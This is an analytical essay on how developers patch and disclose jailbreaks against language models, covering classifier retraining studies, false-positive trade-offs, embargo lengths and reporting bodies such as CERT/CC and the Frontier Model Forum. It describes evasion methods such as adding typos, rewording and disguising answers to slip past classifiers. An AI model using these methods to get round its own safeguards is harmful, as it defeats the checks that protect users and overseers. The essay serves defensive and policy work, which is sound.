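OpenAI's unannounced change of November 2023 is the best-documented example of a patch that detected jailbreak prompts better than it detected the techniques behind them. Shen and colleagues tested widely shared jailbreak prompts on GPT-3.5 before and after the change. After it, 70.9% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time, including those that had previously worked best. The model also refused harmless questions when they were placed inside the old prompts.

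Shen and colleagues then introduced typos into the prompts:

| Words changed | Average success, all prompts | Success of the most effective prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| 1% | 26.9% | 51.7% |
| 5% | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 85.7% |

The average was lower with 10% of words changed than with 5%, perhaps because the extra typos made some prompts hard for the model to follow. Rewording with machine translation or another language model also made many prompts work again. Attackers typically needed fewer than ten rewordings, and sometimes four or fewer, to beat a prompt's success rate after the patch.

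Blocking a technique means stopping harmful requests that use the same method in new words, while still answering harmless requests that look similar. The November change did neither reliably. It still helped against the many people who copy prompts without knowing how to alter them, but it did much less against a group that writes its own.

### Patching a whole class from one example

A year later, in *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing very few of them. They used six published techniques against GPT-4o and two smaller models, each with a classifier that screened users' prompts. For each technique, they gave a language model the observed examples and had it try to write 1,000 similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests.

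Peng and colleagues used these variants to build five kinds of defence. One filtered prompts by text patterns, another retrained the classifier, and a third trained a simple statistical model on numerical summaries of the prompts. The last two worked without retraining the existing systems. One gave the classifier the five most similar known jailbreaks before it classified a prompt, and the other added protective text to the user's message.

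Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example of each technique, retraining cut the success rate by 99.6% for new prompts that used the same technique and by 93.6% for altered versions that the classifier hadn't seen. Text patterns also did well against the original techniques but lost much more of their effect against altered versions.

The generated variants accounted for much of the benefit. Across both kinds of test, the attacks' average success rate was 12% when Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, and about 1.3% when they added the variants. A developer with one report and plenty of computing power can therefore reduce the success rate much further by also training on generated variants.

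A 93.6% reduction may still leave a technique usable. An altered version that worked half the time before the patch would work 3.2% of the time after it, and 22 independent attempts would give an attacker a better than even chance of at least one success. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid patching may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could do great damage. They also warn that attackers who know how the patching works might design techniques to exploit it. The altered versions they tested were not designed to do this.

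Retraining the classifier had little effect on harmless users, though the test may have understated that effect because Peng and colleagues measured false positives on WildChat, the same collection of conversations that supplied the harmless training examples.

### Patching within a day

Ming and colleagues report that between April and June 2026, Sangfor had to update its commercial classifier to cover 15 new threats. Some were jailbreak techniques, and others were harmful subjects the classifier hadn't covered. The company's automated system handled 14 of the 15.

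A typical round took 16 hours. Staff spent two hours confirming the threat and preparing the examples, then software took about five hours to write training data, three to check it and six to retrain the classifier. Two of the six rounds the researchers describe in detail needed extra training and took 24 hours. The same work had taken Sangfor's staff 40 to 90 hours per threat by hand.

The patches also worked on attacks from outside Sangfor's data. Ming and colleagues recreated one published attack for each of three jailbreak techniques, and the final classifier had F1 scores between 92 and 97 out of 100 on these attacks. F1 falls when a classifier misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones.

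The system failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote its examples were weak in that language. It also handles only single exchanges, so it can't yet learn a technique spread over a long conversation. A developer with a much larger classifier or a slower safety review would probably be slower to patch an attack. Several of the researchers worked for Sangfor.

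Even a one-day patch would do little to shorten the life of a privately held technique. In the earlier model, which assumed that patching took 30 days, a technique with five holders lasted 530 days and a public one lasted 31. If patching took one day, the private technique would last 501 days and the public one two. The ratio between them would rise from about 17 to about 250, because faster patching would remove most of the public technique's lifetime and, with it, much of the harm.

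### Retraining before anyone reports a technique

Developers can also continually retrain a classifier on recent traffic. *JailbreaksOverTime* tested this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. People labelled the first month's prompts. After that, the classifier labelled each week's prompts itself, and researchers retrained it on those labels.

The 0.3% miss rate mentioned earlier was as low as the rate when people labelled every prompt. The method worked because public jailbreaks changed gradually, so most new ones resembled old ones closely enough for the classifier to recognise them.

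The method did worse when people labelled only the first week of data. The self-trained classifier then caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% for a classifier that kept receiving human labels. Even the self-trained classifier that started with a full month of labels did badly on two kinds of machine-generated attack unlike anything in its training data, catching only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers. The slower monitoring method described earlier, which tries a suspected jailbreak with other harmful questions, caught 51% and 79%.

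*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) instead looks for prompts that are unlike the classifier's training data. In its own tests, it flagged 96% of jailbreak prompts as unfamiliar, and after a median of two updates it blocked all the attacks. It did much worse on Sangfor's data, where Ming and colleagues found that it flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples for four threats, and none for two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language. They were comparing it with their own system, but the result makes sense, since a detector of unfamiliar prompts will tend to miss harmful ones that look normal.

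### Why a secret technique escapes these patches

These methods all work only if the developer sees an example of the technique and recognises it. *Rapid Response* used as few as one example, while Sangfor's method calls for 30. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) updates its defences weekly or monthly from public collections of jailbreaks and favours the popular ones, so a private technique would never reach it.

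If the developer of a hosted model keeps logs, they will contain examples of any technique used on it, but nobody has labelled those examples as jailbreaks. Automatic retraining could make the problem worse, because if a classifier misses a secret technique and labels its prompts harmless, retraining on those labels may train it to treat such prompts as safe.

The launch of Fable 5 suggests why blocking known techniques isn't enough. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques in single requests for help with cyberattacks, and none worked. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

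A developer can sometimes block techniques it has never seen by changing what its classifiers read. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the user's request and another for the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could disguise an answer so that it seemed harmless when read without the request. They replaced both classifiers with one that reads the request and answer together, which should make many such disguises harder to use, including some that nobody has reported.

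Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old system in 695,000 attempts and two in the new one in 226,000, about half the rate. But with so few cases, a result this good would occur by chance about a quarter of the time even if the two systems were equally strong. Testers also needed 100 hours for the only universal jailbreak of the new system, compared with an average of 27 hours each for four universal jailbreaks of the old one.

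The change increased the compute needed to run the safeguards by about 50%. Cunningham and colleagues later reduced it by having a lightweight classifier screen every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for that version, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

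### The safety margin and the Fable 5 patch

The safety margin, the zone of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose, also gives some protection against unknown techniques. A jailbreak often makes a harmful request look only a little more innocent to the classifier, so some of these requests still fall inside the margin and are blocked.

For cybersecurity, the margin covers a large share of low-risk work, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find. It also catches some debugging and secure coding, which Anthropic doesn't intend to block at all.

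The classifier that Anthropic retrained in June 2026, during the Fable 5 suspension, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic hasn't said how well the new classifier blocks variants, which would be a better measure of whether it patched the technique or only the reported form of it.

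The change caused more false positives during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained about the model's restrictions before the change.

Anthropic relaxed some of the restrictions in September. It allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, but still not to write code to exploit them, and it expected the model's cyber safeguards to interrupt coding sessions about 60% less often. Much of what the Amazon technique had elicited therefore no longer needed a jailbreak. But the margin remained wide because the new model was better at hacking, and Anthropic said the model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

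### How false positives limit a patch

Misuse is so rare that even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are misuse. A classifier that catches 99% of misuse and has a false positive rate of 0.5% blocks 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 500 blocked requests is misuse.

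The table compares that broad patch with an invented narrow one and with a more precise version of the broad one.

| Patch | Misuse caught | False positive rate | Misuse stopped | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 80% | 0.01% | 80 | 1,000 |
| Broad | 99% | 0.5% | 99 | 50,000 |
| Broad but more precise | 99% | 0.05% | 99 | 5,000 |

The broad patch stops 19 more misuses than the narrow one but also blocks 49,000 more harmless requests, or about 2,600 for each extra misuse stopped. That may be worthwhile if the misuse could help someone make a biological weapon, but clearly not if it would only produce rude jokes. A developer should therefore decide how broadly to patch for each kind of harm separately.

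Real classifiers have become more precise. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals on a sample of Anthropic's traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues reduced the share of traffic flagged to 0.05%. In the invented example, those rates would mean about 38,000 and 5,000 blocked requests. These classifiers covered a narrow set of weapons topics. A classifier for hacking may do worse because so much ordinary programming resembles hacking.

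False positives also accumulate over long sessions. If each harmless request independently had a 0.5% chance of being blocked, about 5% of ten-request sessions and 39% of 100-request sessions would include at least one block. Programmers who use AI agents can easily send 100 requests in a session, so a small increase in the false positive rate affects them especially.

False positives from separate patches also add up. Twenty filters that each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless requests would together block 10% of them, or about a million of the 10 million, if their mistakes never overlapped. Retraining one classifier on all 20 techniques lets the developer set a single limit on false positives, though the classifier may then miss more misuse.

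A developer can make blocking less disruptive for users without changing the classifier. Anthropic, for example, has a weaker model answer the requests that Fable 5's safeguards block. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

### Testing, deploying and watching

Tests on a balanced set of prompts can make a patch look much better than it is in use. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the broad classifier above would have an F1 score of about 99 out of 100. On the 10 million requests, its score would be 0.4 out of 100, because nearly everything it blocked would be harmless. Developers should therefore report false positives on ordinary traffic separately.

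They also need a large sample. *Constitutional Classifiers* used 5,000 conversations, in which an increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to about 19 extra refusals. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.05% of those conversations would flag only two or three, too few to tell whether a patch had doubled the rate. Cunningham and colleagues instead ran their classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything, a practice called shadow deployment. This lets staff count and read the mistakes before they affect users.

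Clear rules for release help a developer resist the pressure to rush. Sangfor's system releases a new version only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and hasn't fallen by more than five points on any earlier threat. The system sends versions that score below 90 on the new threat back for new training data, and gives other versions that fail the test further training. After two failures, staff take over.

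A later patch can weaken an earlier one, so staff should keep the reported prompt and its variants as permanent tests. Sangfor trains each version of its classifier from the same starting model on all the examples it has kept, which also lets it discard a bad version without affecting the next. The classifier scored 96.7 on one technique when that technique was first patched and 96.2 five versions later.

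After patching a technique, the developer can check its logs for variants. People who relied on the technique will be among the first to notice the patch, and some will try variants. If an account that used the old technique gets a run of refusals and then starts getting answers again, its user may have found a variant that staff can use to make the next patch. This is a reason to watch some low-risk accounts before banning them. When the misuse could cause serious harm, the developer should ban the account at once, even though it may learn less.

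## Deciding whom to tell, and when

While a developer works on a patch, and after it deploys one, it has to decide who else to tell about the jailbreak technique. It can tell other developers, governments, its users or the public, or it can tell nobody beyond the finder, who already knows. Each additional recipient may be able to prevent some harm but could also leak the technique.

### Telling nobody

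A silent patch is one the developer never announces, like OpenAI's November 2023 change. Staying silent avoids drawing attention to the weakness, but it can't hide the patch from the people who were using the technique.

Software makers also sometimes patch silently. Of the 312 Java-related flaws Heng and colleagues studied, the vendor fixed 18 without any announcement they could trace. Silence creates two risks for software that it doesn't create for a hosted model: users don't know they need to install the update, and attackers can study the changed code.

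The harm from a silent patch falls mostly on people the developer could have warned. Other developers with the same weakness stay exposed, and programmers whose harmless requests suddenly fail don't know why. Outsiders also can't tell how long the patch took. Protecting other developers while they patch is a good reason to delay an announcement, but not to withhold it permanently.

### Techniques that work on several developers' models

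*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs." A technique that works on one company's model often works on others, so the first developer to patch it and publish the details can leave other companies' models exposed.

The invented values from earlier illustrate the danger. Suppose a second developer has the same weakness and needs 30 days to patch it after learning of the technique. Five people are secretly using the technique on its model ten times a day, and publication would raise the number of users to 5,000.

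| Warning before publication | Days public before the second patch | Uses before the second patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1,500,000 |
| 10 days | 20 | 1,000,500 |
| 20 days | 10 | 501,000 |
| 30 days | 0 | 1,500 |

Each day of warning prevents nearly 50,000 uses, until the second developer has had enough time to patch.

The finder could warn the other developers, but an NDA with the first may make it unclear whether that is allowed. Warning them is also tedious. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

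Developers don't seem to pass a finder's report on to their competitors. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence of such sharing. They may have missed some, since confidential sharing would leave little public evidence. But a developer has reason to hesitate, because a warning reveals its own weakness to a rival and helps that rival improve.

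According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the jailbreak technique it describes worked on Anthropic's own models and on other companies' models, and Anthropic confidentially briefed other developers and academics before publishing. The company didn't say how much notice it gave them.

Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing. It wanted more researchers to work on a fix, and it hoped to encourage developers to share such findings. It thought others would soon discover such a simple technique, and that the models of the time did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks. The last reason no longer applies to the strongest models, which Anthropic now restricts because of their hacking abilities. A developer in the same position today would have a stronger case for telling other developers and withholding the method from the public.

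### A case with seven notified companies

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports of software flaws to the companies concerned since 1988. In 2025 it handled two jailbreaks that worked on most of the leading chatbots with almost the same wording. It published a description of both on 25 April, in CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), which also lists when it notified each company:

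| Company | Notified | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 |
| X | 8 April | 17 |

X had about a third as much notice as most of the others. If it needed 30 days to patch, its model would have been exposed for 13 days after publication. CERT/CC didn't explain why some notices went out later. It listed Microsoft's Copilot as affected but gave no notification date for Microsoft.

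CERT/CC wrote that various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it recorded a statement only from DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the first finding a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw in its system, and promised to keep improving its safeguards. Readers therefore couldn't tell which services were still vulnerable, though they could read an outline of both methods. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low severity on their own, which makes publishing an outline easier to defend.

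### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the main standing arrangement between developers. Its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) all signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The agreement covers jailbreaks and other weaknesses, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous capabilities.

The agreement lets recipients use the information only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards, testing models or planning for incidents, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). That should stop a company from using a rival's warning in its marketing.

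The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks under the agreement, and in May the Forum credited the agreement with concrete safety improvements, but it gave no figures for either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the extent of its use made public. The Forum could publish how many techniques members share and how long they typically wait before sharing them, without revealing anything about the techniques.

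A larger problem is that some affected companies don't belong to the Forum. CERT/CC listed eight companies' services as affected by the first of its two jailbreaks, and three of those companies (DeepSeek, Mistral and the company behind Grok) are not members. Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks of the four models in FAR.AI's comparison, so a developer that badly needs warnings may not get them. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies. Until that works, a member that finds a widely shared weakness should also contact nonmembers directly or go through CERT/CC.

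A developer could warn others by sending one example of a jailbreak with a description, instead of a large collection of prompts, and let each recipient generate its own variants. One example could be enough because Peng and colleagues blocked most of a class of jailbreaks after seeing just one.

### Governments

A government can test a patch independently and warn organisations likely to be attacked. Its intelligence agencies may also know who has the technique. Telling a government is risky for the developer, as the Fable 5 suspension showed, because officials may act before anyone has agreed how serious the technique is. An intelligence agency might also prefer to keep a working technique for itself.

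In June 2026 Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them, and provide its threat reports before publication. It set no deadline for these notices and didn't define "significant". For hacking techniques, it could base the definition on its severity scale, for example by counting any jailbreak rated high or critical.

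Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies decide how, when and what to report after AI "breakouts", and that governments are demanding change. Breakouts are a different problem from jailbreaks, but in both cases a developer that uses its own judgement about giving notice can delay it or leave things out.

The Frontier Model Forum warns against making the rules too broad, because companies will share less if sharing a finding with other companies triggers a legal duty to report it. The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already finished its analysis. A government could avoid that problem by asking for a short first notice with the date, the models affected, a provisional severity level and any sign of misuse, and accepting the full analysis later.

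Anthropic also promised to join a government clearing house for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which an executive order of 2 June called for. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws that AI discovers (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts said that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

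Gold Eagle is not a channel for reporting jailbreaks, but one incident can involve both a jailbreak and a software flaw. If someone uses a jailbroken model to find a new flaw in a company's software, the software's maker needs to know about the flaw and the model's developer needs to know about the jailbreak, because fixing one doesn't fix the other.

### Customers and other users

Most people who use a chatbot can do nothing about a jailbreak, but businesses that build products on the model can restrict what an AI agent can access, add their own filters or search their own records for misuse. Those records matter most when a business has a zero data retention agreement, because the developer then doesn't store the business's prompts and outputs.

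A description of a jailbreak that is precise enough to help customers search for it may also be precise enough to copy. A developer could give customers a detector to run on their own records instead of the prompt. It could also advise them to limit an agent's access for a few weeks without explaining the technique.

Users also deserve to know when a patch makes the service worse. Anthropic told Fable 5 users that the new classifier would block more harmless coding requests, which at least gave programmers an explanation. People who run downloaded models need to hear about a corrected version because they have to install it themselves. But publishing the technique with it would expose every copy that hasn't been updated.

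### How long an embargo should last

Embargoes on jailbreaks have been somewhat shorter than the few months traditional for software flaws. CERT/CC allowed most companies 50 days in the case above. In an earlier case involving only OpenAI, it published after 45 days, once the company had mitigated the jailbreak, according to CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). Under its August 2026 disclosure policy, Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, generally waits no more than 60 days, but it will agree to wait longer if the developer is trying in good faith to fix the problem.

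Sixty days should be enough to retrain a classifier, though perhaps not a main model. But a longer embargo gives the technique more time to leak. Suppose 200 employees of the affected companies know about a technique and each has a 1/100,000 chance per day of leaking it, a tenth of the rate assumed earlier for holders. The chance of at least one leak is about 11% over 60 days and 30% over 180. Telling fewer people at each company would reduce both figures.

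A software embargo can usually end when the flaw is fixed, because publication then prompts users to install the fix. Heng and colleagues found fixes for all but seven of their 312 flaws. A jailbreak may never have a complete fix, so an embargo that lasts until the technique stops working entirely could last forever. When Anthropic published its 2024 technique, further training of the model had only delayed the jailbreak, though another defence had cut its success rate from 61% to 2% in one test.

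Transluce generally reports security vulnerabilities to the developer first, but decides case by case for behavioural flaws such as flattery or manipulation. This distinction is sensible for most behavioural flaws, because publicity helps people choose safer products and gives criminals little. But Transluce's policy names universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability, while defining a vulnerability as something with a specific, feasible fix. A universal jailbreak with no known fix doesn't meet that definition. The developer should still hear about it first, since it can ban accounts or restrict access while it looks for a better solution.

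Transluce's disclosure policy has several exceptions. Transluce may withhold dangerous details indefinitely, hold back some attack prompts to test whether a fix works, or give no advance notice to developers that retaliate against researchers. A binding NDA can also override the policy.

Embargo length is easier to agree on if different facts have different release dates. The existence of a jailbreak can become public on a fixed date, whether or not a patch is ready. The method can stay private until every affected developer blocks an agreed share of new variants, such as 99%, and the working prompt may never need to be published.

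### What to publish without the prompt

| Information | When to publish it | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Existence, severity and affected models | When the embargo ends | That searching for a jailbreak is worthwhile |
| Dates of the report, warnings and patch | When the embargo ends | Which developers are slow to patch |
| Share of variants blocked, and change in false positives | After the patch | Roughly how many attempts an attacker needs |
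| General method | After all affected developers have patched | A starting point for new variants |
| Working prompt | Only if the possible harm is minor | The technique itself |
| Dangerous output | Never | Instructions for causing harm |

Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique came close to this. It described what the technique had produced, the share of attempts the new classifier blocked and the effect on harmless users, but didn't print the prompt. A figure for the increase in false positives would have made it more useful.

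Publishing a technique can also raise its score on Anthropic's draft severity scale, so developers should check what it would score if public before deciding how much to disclose.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to see how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long they take to fix. The average time to fix can mislead if it leaves out techniques that remain open. A developer that patched nine techniques in ten days each and left a tenth open for a year could report an average of ten days. Developers should therefore also report how many techniques are still open and how long each has been open. Developers that encourage reports may look worse than those that ignore them, so the figures should include the number of reports each developer received.

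### Sending one report to everyone

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released as a demonstration in July 2026, lets a finder write one report and choose who should receive it. The form has six required questions and up to 30 in all. At launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to accept them.

One of its routes leads to VINCE, CERT/CC's case-management system. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC specialists review each report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if it warrants action. They can also publish a note and assign the flaw a standard identification number. Finders who want the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, to act have had to report through a separate system since 17 November, according to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*.

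Two proposals would go further by creating a body that handles jailbreaks from the first report to publication. CNAS would give the work to CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which would share findings across the US government and authorise public disclosure. Officials could then match their response to the danger by asking for a patch, restricting access or helping likely targets defend themselves. The drawback is that the government would control what the public learns, and the NSA also gathers intelligence.

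Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent organisation that would check finders' identities, grade their reports, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time under a limited embargo. It would then help finders publish and pay them from a fund that developers contribute to. Simultaneous notice would prevent the uneven warnings of the 2025 case, but identity checks could deter pseudonymous finders such as Pliny.

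Either body would have to decide whether to warn foreign companies. CERT/CC notified DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on the same day as OpenAI. A body run by US security agencies might not notify DeepSeek, and its users would then be exposed when the technique became public.

| Arrangement | Who learns of a jailbreak | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six member companies | Operating, extent of use unpublished |
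| CERT/CC | Affected companies, then the public | Operating |
| Transluce's policy | Affected developers, then usually the public | In force for Transluce's own findings |
| Anthropic's government notices | US government | Promised in June 2026 |
| FLARE-AI | Recipients the finder chooses | Launched as a demonstration with few recipients |
| CNAS's central process | US agencies, then others they choose | Proposed |
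| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearing house | Affected developers and governments, then the public | Proposed |

### A central store as a target

A central body would hold working techniques for many companies' models, and a thief who broke in could take them all. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger. By default, FLARE-AI stores nothing centrally, and finders can download a report and send it themselves. This protects against a breach of FLARE-AI's servers, but every recipient still has a copy that could be stolen.

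To compare the risks, suppose six developers each hold ten different working techniques, and any store of techniques has a 1% chance per year of a breach that exposes everything in it.

| Arrangement | Expected number of techniques exposed per year |
|---|---|
| Each developer keeps its own ten | 0.6 |
| A central body also holds all 60 | 1.2 |
| The central body also sends all 60 to every developer | 4.2 |

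The last figure counts a technique again each time a different store exposes it. Adding the central store doubles the expected exposure, but giving everyone a full copy increases it much more. This is a reason to be cautious about exchanging whole collections of jailbreaks, as members of the Forum have done, and about the shared training datasets that Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest.

A central body could reduce the risk by testing each technique on many companies' models, then sending it only to the developers whose models fail. It could also delete the working prompts or move them offline once those developers have patched. If it received 100 techniques a year and each took 30 days to patch, only about eight would be unpatched at any time. Old prompts would still need protection, because small changes can make them work again.

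The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the store small, but a weaker reason not to have a central body. Without a central body, finders who want to warn everyone have to send working techniques to a dozen companies, some of which take reports only by email.
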